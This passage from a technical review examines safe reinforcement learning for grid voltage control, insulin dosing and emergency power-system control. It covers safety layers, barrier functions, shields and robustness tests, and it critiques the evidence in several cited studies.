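Even the DistFlow layer needed a large enough margin. It prevented violations in training with a margin of 0.002 or 0.005, but not with 0.001. The 0.005 margin reduced performance by about 5%. On the 18-node network, leaving out line losses caused voltage errors of 0.0009 to 0.0016. A margin of 0.002 would cover these errors if it applied directly to voltage, but the published formula applies it to the square of the voltage, which allows for a voltage error of only about 0.001. If the software does the same, the largest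 errors exceed the margin, and the lack of violations at 0.002 depended partly on those errors not occurring close to a limit.

Thirty days without a violation are also consistent with a true rate of violations on nearly 10% of days, by the calculation for zero observed violations. The layer used the same line data as the simulator, so the test measured the effect of using a simplified equation but not the effects of incorrect records and unreported switching, which a real network operator would have to deal with.

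### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A safety layer allows the system to go right up to its limit in one step. A control barrier function makes it slow down on the way. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or negative inside the safe region and positive outside. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give this condition for a controller that acts in steps:

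h(next) ≤ (1 − η) h(now), with η between 0 and 1

A filter then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the condition. In the voltage example, h is v − 1.050, so it starts at −0.010. With η = 0.2, h may rise to −0.008, which corresponds to a voltage of 1.042 and an injection of 0.1 Mvar. If the true effect is 0.025 per Mvar, the voltage reaches 1.0425. At every later step the controller closes a quarter of the remaining gap instead of the intended fifth, and the voltage never crosses the limit. With η = 1, the condition is the same as the safety layer's, and the model error pushes the voltage over the limit. The lower η raises the voltage more slowly when the grid needs it.

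A system that starts in the safe region is guaranteed to stay there only if the model is accurate enough and some available action satisfies the condition in every state the system reaches. Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems with such filters: there may be no permitted action, or the filter may leave the system safe but stuck.

Su and colleagues describe a training method that has a similar name but works quite differently, by adding a multiple of log(ε − J_C) to the reward. This term falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost, J_C, approaches its allowance, ε. They class the method as a soft constraint because it is another penalty and does not check individual actions.

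A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a target state, as energy does for a swinging pendulum. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller must make it fall at every step. If V = (v − 1)², the bus at 1.040 has V = 0.0016. Injecting any reactive power would increase V, so a filter based on this function would reject 0.8, 0.5 and even 0.1 Mvar, and require the voltage to come down. This guarantees that the system moves back towards its target. The system also stays within whatever region V ≤ c it started in, so if that region lies inside the safety limits, the system stays within those limits.

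Finding V is the hard part. Su and colleagues report few applications in power systems because the method needs a known function and copes badly with several complicated limits at once. Some researchers train a neural network to act as V and penalise it at sampled states where it fails to fall. That can find a good candidate, but a function that passes at every sampled state may still fail between them. Filters can also include a slack variable that lets V rise when the requirement conflicts with another limit. This keeps the problem solvable, at the price of the guarantee for that step. (Certificates for faults belong with transient stability.)

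### Shields

A shield predicts the result of an action and blocks the action if the result would break a limit. Shields suit discrete choices, such as which line to disconnect, where "the nearest safe action" has no obvious meaning. A shield that looks only one step ahead may allow an action that leads to a state from which every later action is unsafe. A more thorough shield uses a simplified model to work out in advance from which states the controller can remain safe, but this becomes difficult for a large or uncertain system.

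Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a one-step shield in Grid2Op, a power grid simulator. When a high-level policy proposes an action, the shield simulates the next step and blocks the action if it would overload a line. Malik trained the policy only on a small grid, then used it on a large one without retraining. In the table, a loading of 1 means a line is at its full rating, and episodes last at most 200 steps.

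| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Plain RL | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Small grid, normal | Plain RL with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Small grid, normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Small grid, line outage | Plain RL | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Plain RL with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
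| Small grid, line outage | Hierarchical RL with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain RL | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical RL | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical RL with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In the outage test, plain RL with a shield still reached an average peak of 1.14, which contradicts Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety whatever the quality of the policy. According to the appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing. This may explain the result, because doing nothing won't relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. A one-step shield of this kind can stop the controller from making the situation worse, but it can't correct an existing overload.

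The large-grid results don't support the paper's conclusion that plain RL is insufficient. Plain RL survived every step with a peak of 0.88, almost the same as the full system's 0.87. The paper describes the "shield only" test in two ways, and the result is a problem under both. If the shield was filtering random actions, even a random policy survived all 200 steps with the shield, so the test was too easy to separate the controllers. If it was filtering the plain RL policy, adding the shield made the peak slightly worse.

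The tests used few episodes, with 30 for the normal test, 20 for the outage test and apparently five for the large grid. The paper gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and the preprint still contains a note about replacing its figures. The results are weak evidence that this shield works, but they are a reason to test shields on grids properly.

### Conservative offline RL

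Conservative Q-learning is a common remedy for the inflated values that offline learners give to actions missing from their records. It adds a term to the error that training minimises:

β × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ]

The sum runs over all possible actions, a_rec is the recorded action, and β sets the strength. The first part is close to the highest value the network assigns to any action. Reducing the whole term therefore lowers the value of whichever action the network rates highest, unless the records contain it. If a 12-unit insulin dose never appears in the data but the network wrongly rates it highest, training lowers its value until a recorded dose is rated higher.

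With a large enough β, the policy's estimated value is, on average, no higher than its true value. This limits overestimation of reward but does not itself keep glucose within limits. If the old pump often caused low glucose after exercise, a conservative policy may give similar doses.

### Limits in medical devices

Medical devices mostly use simple fixed rules, which have the advantage that a clinician can check them. The insulin-on-board limit is a good example. Insulin keeps working for several hours after a dose, so the pump estimates how much is still active and caps the total:

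dose = the smaller of the proposed dose and (cap − insulin on board), and never below zero

Suppose the cap on active insulin is 6 units, 4.5 units are still active and the policy proposes 2.5. The pump delivers 1.5. This rule guards against a series of doses that are each within the maximum for a single dose but add up to a dangerous total. It is in effect a safety layer that uses a curve of how quickly insulin wears off as its model. If insulin wears off more slowly than the curve predicts in a particular patient, more is active than the pump calculates.

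Low-glucose suspension stops insulin delivery when measured or forecast glucose falls below a threshold. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a straight-line forecast gives 40 mg/dL in half an hour, so the pump stops delivery immediately. It has to act early because it can't remove insulin already in the body, and a pump that delivers only insulin can't raise glucose. A barrier function on current glucose alone would face the same difficulty, because by the time glucose nears the limit, there may be no action left that keeps it safe.

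For a brain stimulator, the designer or clinician sets permitted ranges for current, pulse width and frequency, and the device cuts back any request outside them. Separate ranges may not be enough, because the charge in a pulse is its current multiplied by its width. A pulse of 3 milliamps for 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs, and doubling both current and width quadruples the charge. The device therefore needs a limit on charge too. All of these limits apply only to the stimulation settings, so a setting within them can still cause side effects or fail to relieve symptoms.

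A device can also fall back on a conventional controller, such as a pump's preset background dose, when the sensor fails or the policy's output makes no sense. The patient is then as safe as the conventional controller can make them, provided the device switches while that controller can still recover the situation.

In surgery, a person may set the limits. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes the AquaBeam robot, which removes prostate tissue by itself but follows a surgeon's plan. Research on learned surgical control rarely includes such safeguards. Of the applied studies among the 220 reviewed in the paper, fewer than 3% reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation aligned with regulation.

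### How much of the safety is learned

When a policy runs with a wrapper, researchers can't tell from the violation count which of the two kept the system safe. They need to test the policy alone, the policy with the wrapper, and a trivial or conventional controller with the same wrapper, and report how often the wrapper intervened and by how much.

In Malik's normal test on the small grid, plain RL survived 164 steps, random actions with a shield survived 102, and plain RL with a shield survived 188, so the learned policy contributed more to survival than the shield did. After a line outage, the shield mattered much more, lengthening survival from 50 steps to 158. A policy could plausibly cope with conditions like those in training and rely on its shield in others, but one small preprint can't establish this. The hierarchical controller survived all 200 steps after an outage, and the shield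 rarely intervened, blocking only one action in every four episodes. But Malik reports no outage test of that policy without a shield, or of a controller that never acts. A policy that mostly chose to do nothing would also have had few actions blocked.

In the study by Hou and colleagues, the safety came from the layer, since the same learning algorithm averaged 14 violations a day without it and none with it. The layer may also account for much of the good performance. The aim was to keep voltages within limits with the smallest total adjustment, and in the study's formulation one step's adjustments don't restrict the next. If a controller always proposed zero adjustment, the layer would find the adjustments with the smallest sum of squares that keep the voltages safe, which is close to the aim. The study did not test such a controller, so it is unclear what the learned policy added.

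Their training method also does little to make the policy itself safe. Whenever the policy proposes a dangerous action, the layer corrects it and the algorithm learns from the reward for the corrected action, so a dangerous proposal can score as well as a safe one. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the layer corrected an action or how the trained policy behaves without it. An operator would need this information before relying on the policy during a fault in the layer or its sensors.

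## Robustness when the real grid or patient differs from the model

A policy can stay within every limit in its training simulator and still break those limits on a real grid or in a real patient. Robustness is how well safety and performance hold up in the real system. It depends on the policy's margin from its limits as well as the simulator's accuracy. A rough simulator may be good enough if the policy stays well clear of its limits, but if the policy operates close to them, a small error can cause a violation, as with the safety layer whose voltage model was 20% too low.

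Control engineers have studied robustness to differences between a system and its model since the 1960s. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) write a system's next state as f(s, a) + η, where s is the current state, a is the action, f describes the system's normal behaviour and η is an outside disturbance, such as a sudden change in demand. A robust policy keeps the state near its target despite η, on average or with high probability. If the model has a wrong line parameter, or the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin, the real f differs from the modelled one, so the error recurs every time the policy acts.

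### Training for the worst case or for the average

Robust RL trains a policy against a set U of possible systems. It looks for the policy that does best in whichever system M suits it least:

maximise over π: the minimum over M in U of J_R(π, M), subject to J_C(π, M) ≤ ε for every M in U

Domain randomisation is easier to run. The simulator draws a new M at random for each episode, and the policy maximises its average reward:

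maximise over π: the average over M of J_R(π, M)

Suppose glucose is 190 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 30, 60 or 90 mg/dL, depending on the patient. One dosing rule sets the dose so that the average result is 100. Another sets it to get as close to 100 as possible without taking any patient's glucose below 70.

| Rule | Dose | Least sensitive patient | Middle patient | Most sensitive patient |
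|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result of 100 | 1.5 units | 145 | 100 | 55 |
| Nobody below 70 | 1.33 units | 150 | 110 | 70 |

The worst-case rule protects the most sensitive patient but leaves the other two with slightly high glucose. It protects only the patients in the set, so someone whose glucose falls by 110 per unit of insulin would end at 43. If the designer widens the set to include a fall of 120 per unit, the dose drops to 1 unit and the middle patient ends at 130.

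A designer can also add a safety limit to randomised training, but if the limit applies to the average, some patients can still do badly. Adversarial training comes closer to the worst case by having a second learner choose disturbances that make the first perform worse. However, Kwon, Lamp and Feng note in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that studies of both approaches have mostly measured reward and seldom checked whether safety limits still hold. Su and colleagues describe robust RL with probabilistic safety limits as underexplored in power systems.

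### Wrong line data and lost lines

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, worked with the grid operator ISO New England on questions that its control-room staff would ask. Their agents adjust equipment, such as generator voltage setpoints, to bring every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. An agent scores higher if it succeeds in fewer steps.

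They used three grids. The IEEE 14-bus system is a small standard test case, the Illinois 200-bus system is a synthetic grid with 49 generators, and ISO New England's own model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 circuit breakers. Merging buses separated only by breakers reduced the ISO New England model to about 1,200 buses for the analysis.

| Test | Grid | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong line impedances | 14-bus and 200-bus | Training used an error of 8% or 20% on one line, or random errors of up to 20% either way on all lines. Testing used the exact model |
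| Outages | 200-bus | Loss of one of the ten most heavily loaded lines |
| Outages | ISO New England | 20 selected losses of one or two components |
| New outages | ISO New England | 10 losses of one or two components that were not in training |

The researchers ran the impedance test with 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, and repeated it with different random seeds. On the 200-bus grid, agents trained on wrong data still came close to the best possible score and usually corrected the voltages in one step. When the researchers added power losses to the reward, the errors had more effect on those losses. In the last test, the agent corrected every violation in one step across 5,000 scenarios.

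The results are encouraging, but the impedance test was fairly gentle because random errors partly cancel. If ten equal lines in a row each have an independent error of up to 20%, the typical error in their total impedance is under 4%. A systematic mistake, such as records that understate every line by 20%, would not cancel. The researchers also did not test wrong impedances in the ISO New England model, the most realistic grid they used.

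Shi and colleagues plot scores but do not give the share of cases that succeeded, so the outage results are hard to turn into a success rate. On the New England plots, a score of 500 means the outage itself had removed the voltage violation before the agent acted, so these cases raise the average without testing the agent. The 5,000 scenarios with new outages contain only ten different outages, and ten independent successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

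Shi and colleagues did not retrain any agent after a change, so their study gives no estimate of what retraining would recover. Despite the study's title, they ran all the tests in simulation, with the exact version of the model as the "real" grid.

### Missing measurements, delays and weather

Distribution networks often have few sensors. Liu, Guo and Xu (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, trained controllers for networks where the operator measures fewer than 10% of bus voltages, so the controller does not receive the full state and nobody can calculate its true reward.

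The reward relies on two facts about the network. With demand and local generation fixed, cutting losses by 1 kW also cuts the power entering at the substation by 1 kW, so one meter there is enough to track changes in losses. Neighbouring voltages also tend to move together, so improving the measured ones should improve the others. Because the network's full state is hidden, the same few readings could come from a healthy network or one in trouble, so the controller learns from a pessimistic estimate of each action's value.

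They report fewer voltage violations in simulation than with an ordinary value estimate. But the reward counts violations only at measured buses, and the controller improves the other buses only indirectly. A violation rate calculated from the same sensors could be zero even when the voltage is too high at an unmeasured house at the end of the line.

Late measurements cause a different kind of failure. With current data, a controller that removes the whole measured voltage error at each step corrects an error of 0.01 immediately. If the data are one step old, it makes the same correction twice and overshoots, and the voltage swings between 0.01 too high and 0.01 too low indefinitely. Training without delays does not teach a policy to make smaller corrections.

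Unusual weather can cause several of these problems at once. A storm might cut lines, reduce solar output and interrupt communications in the same hour. Shi and colleagues varied demand and generation widely, but they tested impedance errors and outages separately, and passing those tests is weak evidence that a controller can handle such problems together. They leave extreme levels of renewable generation to future work.

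### When other operators change their controls

A controller's environment also includes the other controllers on the grid. A policy trained while neighbouring operators use conventional methods will face a different grid once those operators adopt AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines a simplified version of this problem. In its model, some operators choose how much power to generate and others choose how much demand to serve. Each has its own payoff, but all incur a penalty when supply and demand do not match.

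In each of 1,000 rounds, one randomly chosen operator changes its decision. It usually makes a good choice and occasionally a poor one. An operator with AI can choose any available action, while one without AI can move only a little from its present position. The researchers ran 50 simulations at each level of adoption, from one AI operator of each type to twelve.

With few AI operators, the total payoff rose to near its maximum of about zero and stayed there. With more of them it rose faster, but more of the simulations later fell to a stable level of about −4.5 million. (The paper gives the number in its best case, which was both fast and stable, as three of each type in one place and six in another.)

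The fall occurs because small moves cannot easily offset a large one. Suppose a generator with AI makes a rare bad choice and cuts output by 50 MW. If the others can each change by only 5 MW, ten of them must raise output to restore the balance. Communication faults may stop some from acting, and another generator with AI may make its own large mistake before they finish. A generator without AI could have cut only 5 MW, which one other generator could offset.

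When the researchers restricted AI operators to small moves too, the simulations settled at about −970,000, which is much better than the collapse but far worse than the result of about −15,000 with one AI operator of each type. Giving AI operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or better judgement, one at a time, did not cause the same fall.

The problem arises in the model because operators without AI can't make large enough corrections. A RAND article about the work attributes it partly to those operators struggling to make sense of unexpected moves, but the model doesn't include operators interpreting each other's moves. "AI" in the model means a wider choice of actions, and none of the operators is a trained RL policy. The working paper has not had formal peer review, and its model has no overloaded lines or spreading failures. The paper is a reasonable argument for limiting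 how far one controller can move at a time and for testing learned controllers together, but it is not a forecast for a real grid.

### One policy, many patients

Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, warned that differences between patients might limit RL in medicine because each patient would need individual tuning.

Kwon and colleagues tested how eight safe RL algorithms perform on simulated patients other than the one used for training. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals for patients with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each condition and age group, the researchers trained on one patient and then tested the unchanged policy on nine others for seven days. The goal was to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk score below 5.

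Seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with 83–89% of time in range and risk scores of 3.3 to 4.8. On unseen patients, all seven missed both targets, with 74–78% of time in range and risk scores of 5.7 to 6.6. The eighth, projection-based constrained policy optimisation, kept the training patients in range only 37% of the time, so it had failed to learn the task.

Training on one patient is a severe test, and a developer could train on many. But these figures are averages over the unseen patients, and the standard deviations measure variation between training runs, not between patients. An average of 76% could mean that all nine patients were at 76%, or that eight were at 82% and one was at 28%. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a study of offline RL for insulin, reports the median across patients and training runs, which would stay the same however badly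 the worst patient did.

Results by group are more informative than an overall average. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of RL in healthcare, describes a policy for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in simulated patients. The policy kept patients with normal sensitivity in the target range 92.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for sensitive patients and 90.5% for highly sensitive ones. The sensitive group therefore spent about 40% more time out of range than the normal group. These figures are group averages, so a developer would also need to report the worst individual results.

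Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts glucose for two hours and makes risky actions less likely. In type 1 diabetes, it reduced the rate of low-glucose events under one algorithm from 12.4% to 5.5%. A simpler shield with fixed rules reduced it further, to 1.8%, but raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%. (These rates cannot be shares of time, because the original rates and the time in range add up to less than 100%.)

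The shield also has a robustness problem. Its forecasts had an average error of 2.8 mg/dL in the main test, but for unseen patients the error ranged from 8 in some adult groups to 30 in children with type 1 diabetes. The shield acts on forecasts below 80 to keep glucose above 70, and a margin of 10 is unlikely to be enough for those children. Noise caused repeated unnecessary corrections when glucose was between 60 and 80, so the researchers switch off the forecast check in that range, leaving the patient dependent on the policy that the shield is supposed to check.

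### Changes within one patient

The same person can respond differently to insulin from day to day. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes a simulator that represents this by varying insulin sensitivity within and between days for 100 virtual adults. The simulator also adds snacks of varying size at slightly irregular times, and gives patients carbohydrates whenever glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. Giving carbohydrates this way is realistic for someone who is awake, but it can hide how far glucose would have fallen during sleep.

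Meals are easier to simulate than most other changes. *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose* reports that RL can adapt to carbohydrate-counting errors in simulation. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make their shield's forecasts wrong. In their tests, time in range under the best shielded algorithm fell from 86% to 79% when patients followed only 75% of recommendations.

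Sensor drift is harder to detect because it affects both the controller and the safety check. If a glucose sensor reads 15 mg/dL too high, a patient at 55 mg/dL appears to be at 70. Neither the policy nor a shield using the same sensor detects a violation, and the violation rate calculated afterwards doesn't count one. A second measurement, such as a finger-prick test, can reveal the error.

Illness and other drugs can change the response to insulin for days. An infection or a course of steroids often raises the amount of insulin a patient needs. A controller that adapts by giving larger doses becomes dangerous when the patient recovers unless it reduces them quickly enough, and a test that covers only the start of an illness would miss this danger.

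### Why retraining needs new tests

Before an operator can retrain the policy for a changed grid or patient, someone has to notice the change and measure it. Retraining on a simulator that still has the wrong line data will not help. Something also has to control the system in the meantime. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, since Shi and colleagues' agents took about 18 minutes to train on the 14-bus grid and 25 minutes on the 200-bus grid.

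Retraining also makes earlier evidence less useful. Adjusting a neural network to improve its actions in one situation can change them in others, so the old policy's clean record doesn't show that the new one is safe. The operator can rerun simulated tests overnight, but evidence from live operation takes far longer to collect. On a grid with 20 serious faults a year, a policy would need 15 years to encounter 300, and if the operator retrains it every month, each version will encounter fewer than two on average.

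The operator needs new tests even if it keeps the old policy, because that policy was tested on a grid that has since changed. Running the updated policy alongside the old one without carrying out its actions is a sensible first step, although this can't show how the grid would have responded to them.

Retraining is harder to justify with patients. Kwon and colleagues say that retraining by trial and error is unethical, and that methods designed to adapt quickly may break safety limits while they adapt. The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* had 30 days of warm-up with each virtual patient before a 14-day evaluation, and a real patient would have to go through the same warm-up. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* used the same training settings in every experiment, because new settings would have to be tested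 on the patient.

Changing only a small part of the controller may be safer. Adaptive control adjusts the parameters of a simple model during operation, and engineers often use Lyapunov functions to prove that the system stays stable as those parameters change. On a simulated running robot, Vernade and colleagues use RL to choose the movements and an adaptive controller to correct for changes in the joints. Kwon and colleagues' shield fits a few weights to each patient's recent data and leaves the policy unchanged, but this reduced its forecast errors by only 1% to 10%.

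## Transient stability and learned emergency control

Most of the grid tests described so far check voltages and line loadings after the simulated grid has settled. But a short circuit can throw a generator out of step with the rest of the grid in less than a second, before the grid settles. Transient stability is the generators' ability to stay in step after a large, sudden disturbance like this. A grid can lack transient stability even when its controller respects every steady-state limit.

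### What a short circuit does to a generator

The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step with one another. Each rotor runs slightly ahead of the grid's voltage, by the rotor angle, δ. As δ increases, the generator exports more power, up to a peak at 90 degrees, and then less. In normal operation, the generator exports as much power as the turbine supplies, so the rotor's speed stays constant.

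A nearby short circuit pulls the voltage towards zero, so the generator can export almost no power. The turbine can't reduce its power that quickly, and the surplus accelerates the rotor, increasing its angle relative to the grid. Circuit breakers then isolate the fault. Because the angle is now larger, the generator exports more power than before the fault, which slows the rotor. But if the rotor has gained too much speed, it swings so far past 90 degrees that exports drop below the turbine's power again. The rotor then accelerates out of step with the grid, and relays have to disconnect the generator.

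The swing equation describes this motion. For one machine connected to a very large grid, and ignoring friction and other damping, it is:

(2H / ω_s) × d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_max sin δ

P_m is the mechanical power from the turbine and P_max is the most power the generator could export, both as multiples of its rated power. The inertia constant H is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotor could supply the rated power. The normal speed ω_s is 377 radians per second on a 60 Hz grid.

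Suppose H is 5 seconds, P_m is 0.8, and P_max is 2.0 before and after the fault and zero during it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Before the fault, exports equal the turbine's power, so 2.0 sin δ = 0.8 and the starting angle is 23.6 degrees. The same equation holds at 156.4 degrees, which is the point of no return.
2. During the fault the rotor accelerates at 377 × 0.8 / 10 = 30.2 radians per second squared, so after t seconds the angle is 23.6 + 864t² degrees.
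3. The energy that the rotor gains during the fault must be no more than it can lose before reaching 156.4 degrees. On a graph of power against angle these energies are two areas, which gives the test its name, the equal-area criterion. The areas match when cos δ_c = (P_m / P_max)(δ_max − δ₀) + cos δ_max. Here δ₀ is the starting angle, δ_max is the point of no return, both in radians, and δ_c is the critical angle, the largest at which the breakers can still save the machine. It comes to about 89 degrees.
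4. The rotor reaches that angle after √((89.4 − 23.6) / 864) = 0.28 seconds. This is the critical clearing time.

| Breakers clear the fault after | Angle at that moment | Largest angle reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 32° | 47° |
| 0.20 s | 58° | 84° |
| 0.25 s | 78° | 115° |
| 0.27 s | 87° | 137° |
| 0.30 s | 101° | No limit: the machine loses step |

The outcome changes abruptly near the stability boundary. A delay from 0.25 to 0.27 seconds adds 22 degrees to the swing, and with slightly more delay the machine loses step. In *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, a 2026 study, a simulated generator stays in step after a fault if it was producing 665 MW beforehand but loses step at 670 MW, even though its rating allows the higher output.

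The critical clearing time also depends on conditions that a grid controller can change or has to work with. In the example, halving the inertia shortens it from 0.28 to 0.20 seconds. This matters because wind and solar plants connected through power electronics usually add little inertia. If the breakers isolate the fault by opening a line, and the remaining lines can carry a peak of only 1.4, the critical clearing time is 0.22 seconds.

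### Why a five-minute controller cannot help

A controller like the one Diao and colleagues installed in Jiangsu acts every five minutes, an interval about 1,100 times as long as the critical clearing time. A fault, the resulting swing and any loss of synchronism will nearly always be over before the controller acts again.

It can still affect the outcome through the state it leaves the grid in. Suppose it reduces network losses by raising the example generator's output from 0.8 to 1.0. All voltages and line loadings might still be within their limits, but the critical clearing time falls to 0.21 seconds. If the breakers take 0.25 seconds to clear the fault, the generator loses step, whereas it would have survived at its old output. The violation rate for voltages and line loadings would be zero in both cases.

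One way to catch this is to simulate faults from the states that a policy chooses. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) does this for 20 episodes and compares the shortest critical clearing time at the final state under its RL agent and under business as usual. It counts the system as unstable once any machine's angle differs from a reference machine's by more than 360 degrees. This threshold is workable for scoring a simulation, but an emergency controller that waited for it would act far too late, because the example machine can no longer recover once its angle passes 156.4 degrees.

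### Other kinds of stability

Papers on learned grid control often use "stability" without saying which kind they tested. The four conditions below can fail separately.

| Condition | What goes wrong when it fails | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transient stability | Generators fall out of step after a fault | Under a second to several seconds |
| Voltage stability | Voltages keep falling or don't recover | Seconds to minutes |
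| Frequency stability | Generation and demand stay too far out of balance | Seconds to minutes |
| Steady-state limits | The settled grid has a bad voltage or an overloaded line | Minutes or longer |

Voltage can collapse even while all generators remain synchronized. In a simulated example from *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grid loses one circuit of a line that imports power, and the voltage at the customers' end drops. A transformer gradually restores that voltage by automatically adjusting its ratio, but this draws more reactive power from the local generator, which eventually can't supply it. Electric motors can cause a second kind of collapse by stalling at low voltage.

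*Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) shows how loosely researchers use the terms. It compares an RL controller with one based on a Lyapunov function and reports that both improve "transient stability". In its tests, demand suddenly rises or falls, and both controllers damp the resulting oscillations. Damping is useful, but a change in demand doesn't cut off a generator's exports as a nearby short circuit does, so these tests can't show that the generators would stay in step after a short circuit.

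### Emergency control as a learning problem

Emergency control is fast action after a fault to stop a collapse. An RL controller usually observes voltages, frequencies and sometimes rotor angles, which sensors called phasor measurement units can report many times a second. It can disconnect customers (load shedding), disconnect generators, or tell batteries to absorb or supply power. Disconnecting a generator can help because it removes some of the power that is speeding up nearby generators.

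The reward has to balance the risk of a collapse against unnecessary disconnections. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse and 10 for disconnecting a district, the best policy disconnects the district whenever the probability that this would avert a collapse is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 disconnections would be unnecessary. The designer who sets the two penalties is therefore implicitly deciding how many unnecessary disconnections customers should tolerate.

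Researchers score the result with measures such as these:

- The largest rotor-angle difference between any two generators shows how close they came to losing step.
- The frequency nadir is the lowest frequency after the disturbance. Relays start disconnecting customers if it goes too low.
- The rate of change of frequency shows how much time there is to respond. Just after a loss of generation it is about f₀ × ΔP / (2H), where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the missing power as a share of the generators' rating.

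A good nadir doesn't imply a small angle difference. Two groups of generators can swing against each other while the average frequency barely moves.

Even a correct action may come too late. Suppose the breakers in the earlier example open at 0.30 seconds, just after the critical time. A battery beside the generator could still keep it in synchronism by immediately absorbing about half of the turbine's power. If the battery starts a tenth of a second later, the rotor has reached 143 degrees, and even absorbing all of the turbine's power won't prevent the loss of synchronism. The 100 to 300 milliseconds per decision that Su and colleagues give for emergency control can therefore be too slow for a fault near a generator, though slower swings and voltage recovery allow more time.

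### Load shedding after a fault

Much of the early work concerned voltage recovery. After a fault, stalled motors can keep the voltage low for seconds, and conventional relays disconnect customers in steps when the local voltage stays below a threshold. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* that these relays are fast but don't coordinate between substations and can disconnect more customers than necessary. A 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, had applied deep Q-learning to the problem. A later version replaced Q-learning with a random search over the weights of a neural network, which was easier to run on many processors.

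Neither version had an explicit safety guarantee, so Vu and colleagues added a barrier term to the reward. They simulated the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid with ten generators. The controller observes voltages at four buses and the load still connected at three of them, and at each step it can disconnect up to 20% of the original load at each of those three. Voltages must recover to 0.8 of nominal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, to 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The barrier term subtracts a multiple of

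1 / (V − limit)²

for each bus, where V is its voltage. The penalty grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit. Vu and colleagues argue that training raises the expected reward, so the reward can't fall to minus infinity and the voltages will almost surely not cross their limits.

The argument fails because the voltage can get past the limit without ever being exactly at it. The barrier term is the same size at equal distances above and below the limit. With a limit of 0.9, it is 10,000 at voltages of both 0.91 and 0.89, and it falls to 100 at 0.80. A bus can also go into violation without any change in its voltage, because the limit jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 half a second after the fault clears. A bus at 0.85 is safe just before that moment and in violation just after it, and the barrier term is 400 both times. Other parts of the reward penalise low voltages, but only as ordinary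 penalties. The barrier term is a soft constraint, like the logarithmic barrier that Su and colleagues describe.

The method still did better than the ordinary RL controller in both tests that Vu and colleagues report. After a fault at bus 4, which was in the training set, the ordinary controller left three buses below 0.9 at the half-second deadline, while all four buses recovered on time with the barrier term. The other test was a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set. But the training set had only nine scenarios, from three locations and three durations, and one of the durations was zero, so only six contained a fault. Vu and colleagues also don't report how much load each controller disconnected. The better recovery may have come from disconnecting more customers, which RL was supposed to avoid.

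Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) report in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their combination of RL and an expert system acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional under-voltage relay. For an operator deciding whether to replace relays, this comparison is more relevant than one between RL methods, since a new RL method can outperform an older one without outperforming the equipment already in service.

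### Keeping generators in step

*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies RL to rotor angles directly. It also uses the 39-bus system, with a battery and a separate policy at each of the ten generators. Each policy receives only five numbers: its own generator's frequency and angle deviations, its previous command, and the frequency deviations of the two generators with the strongest electrical links to its own. It then sets how much power the battery absorbs or supplies. The reward penalises deviations, battery use and abrupt changes of command, with a large penalty for losing synchronism and a bonus for settling quickly.

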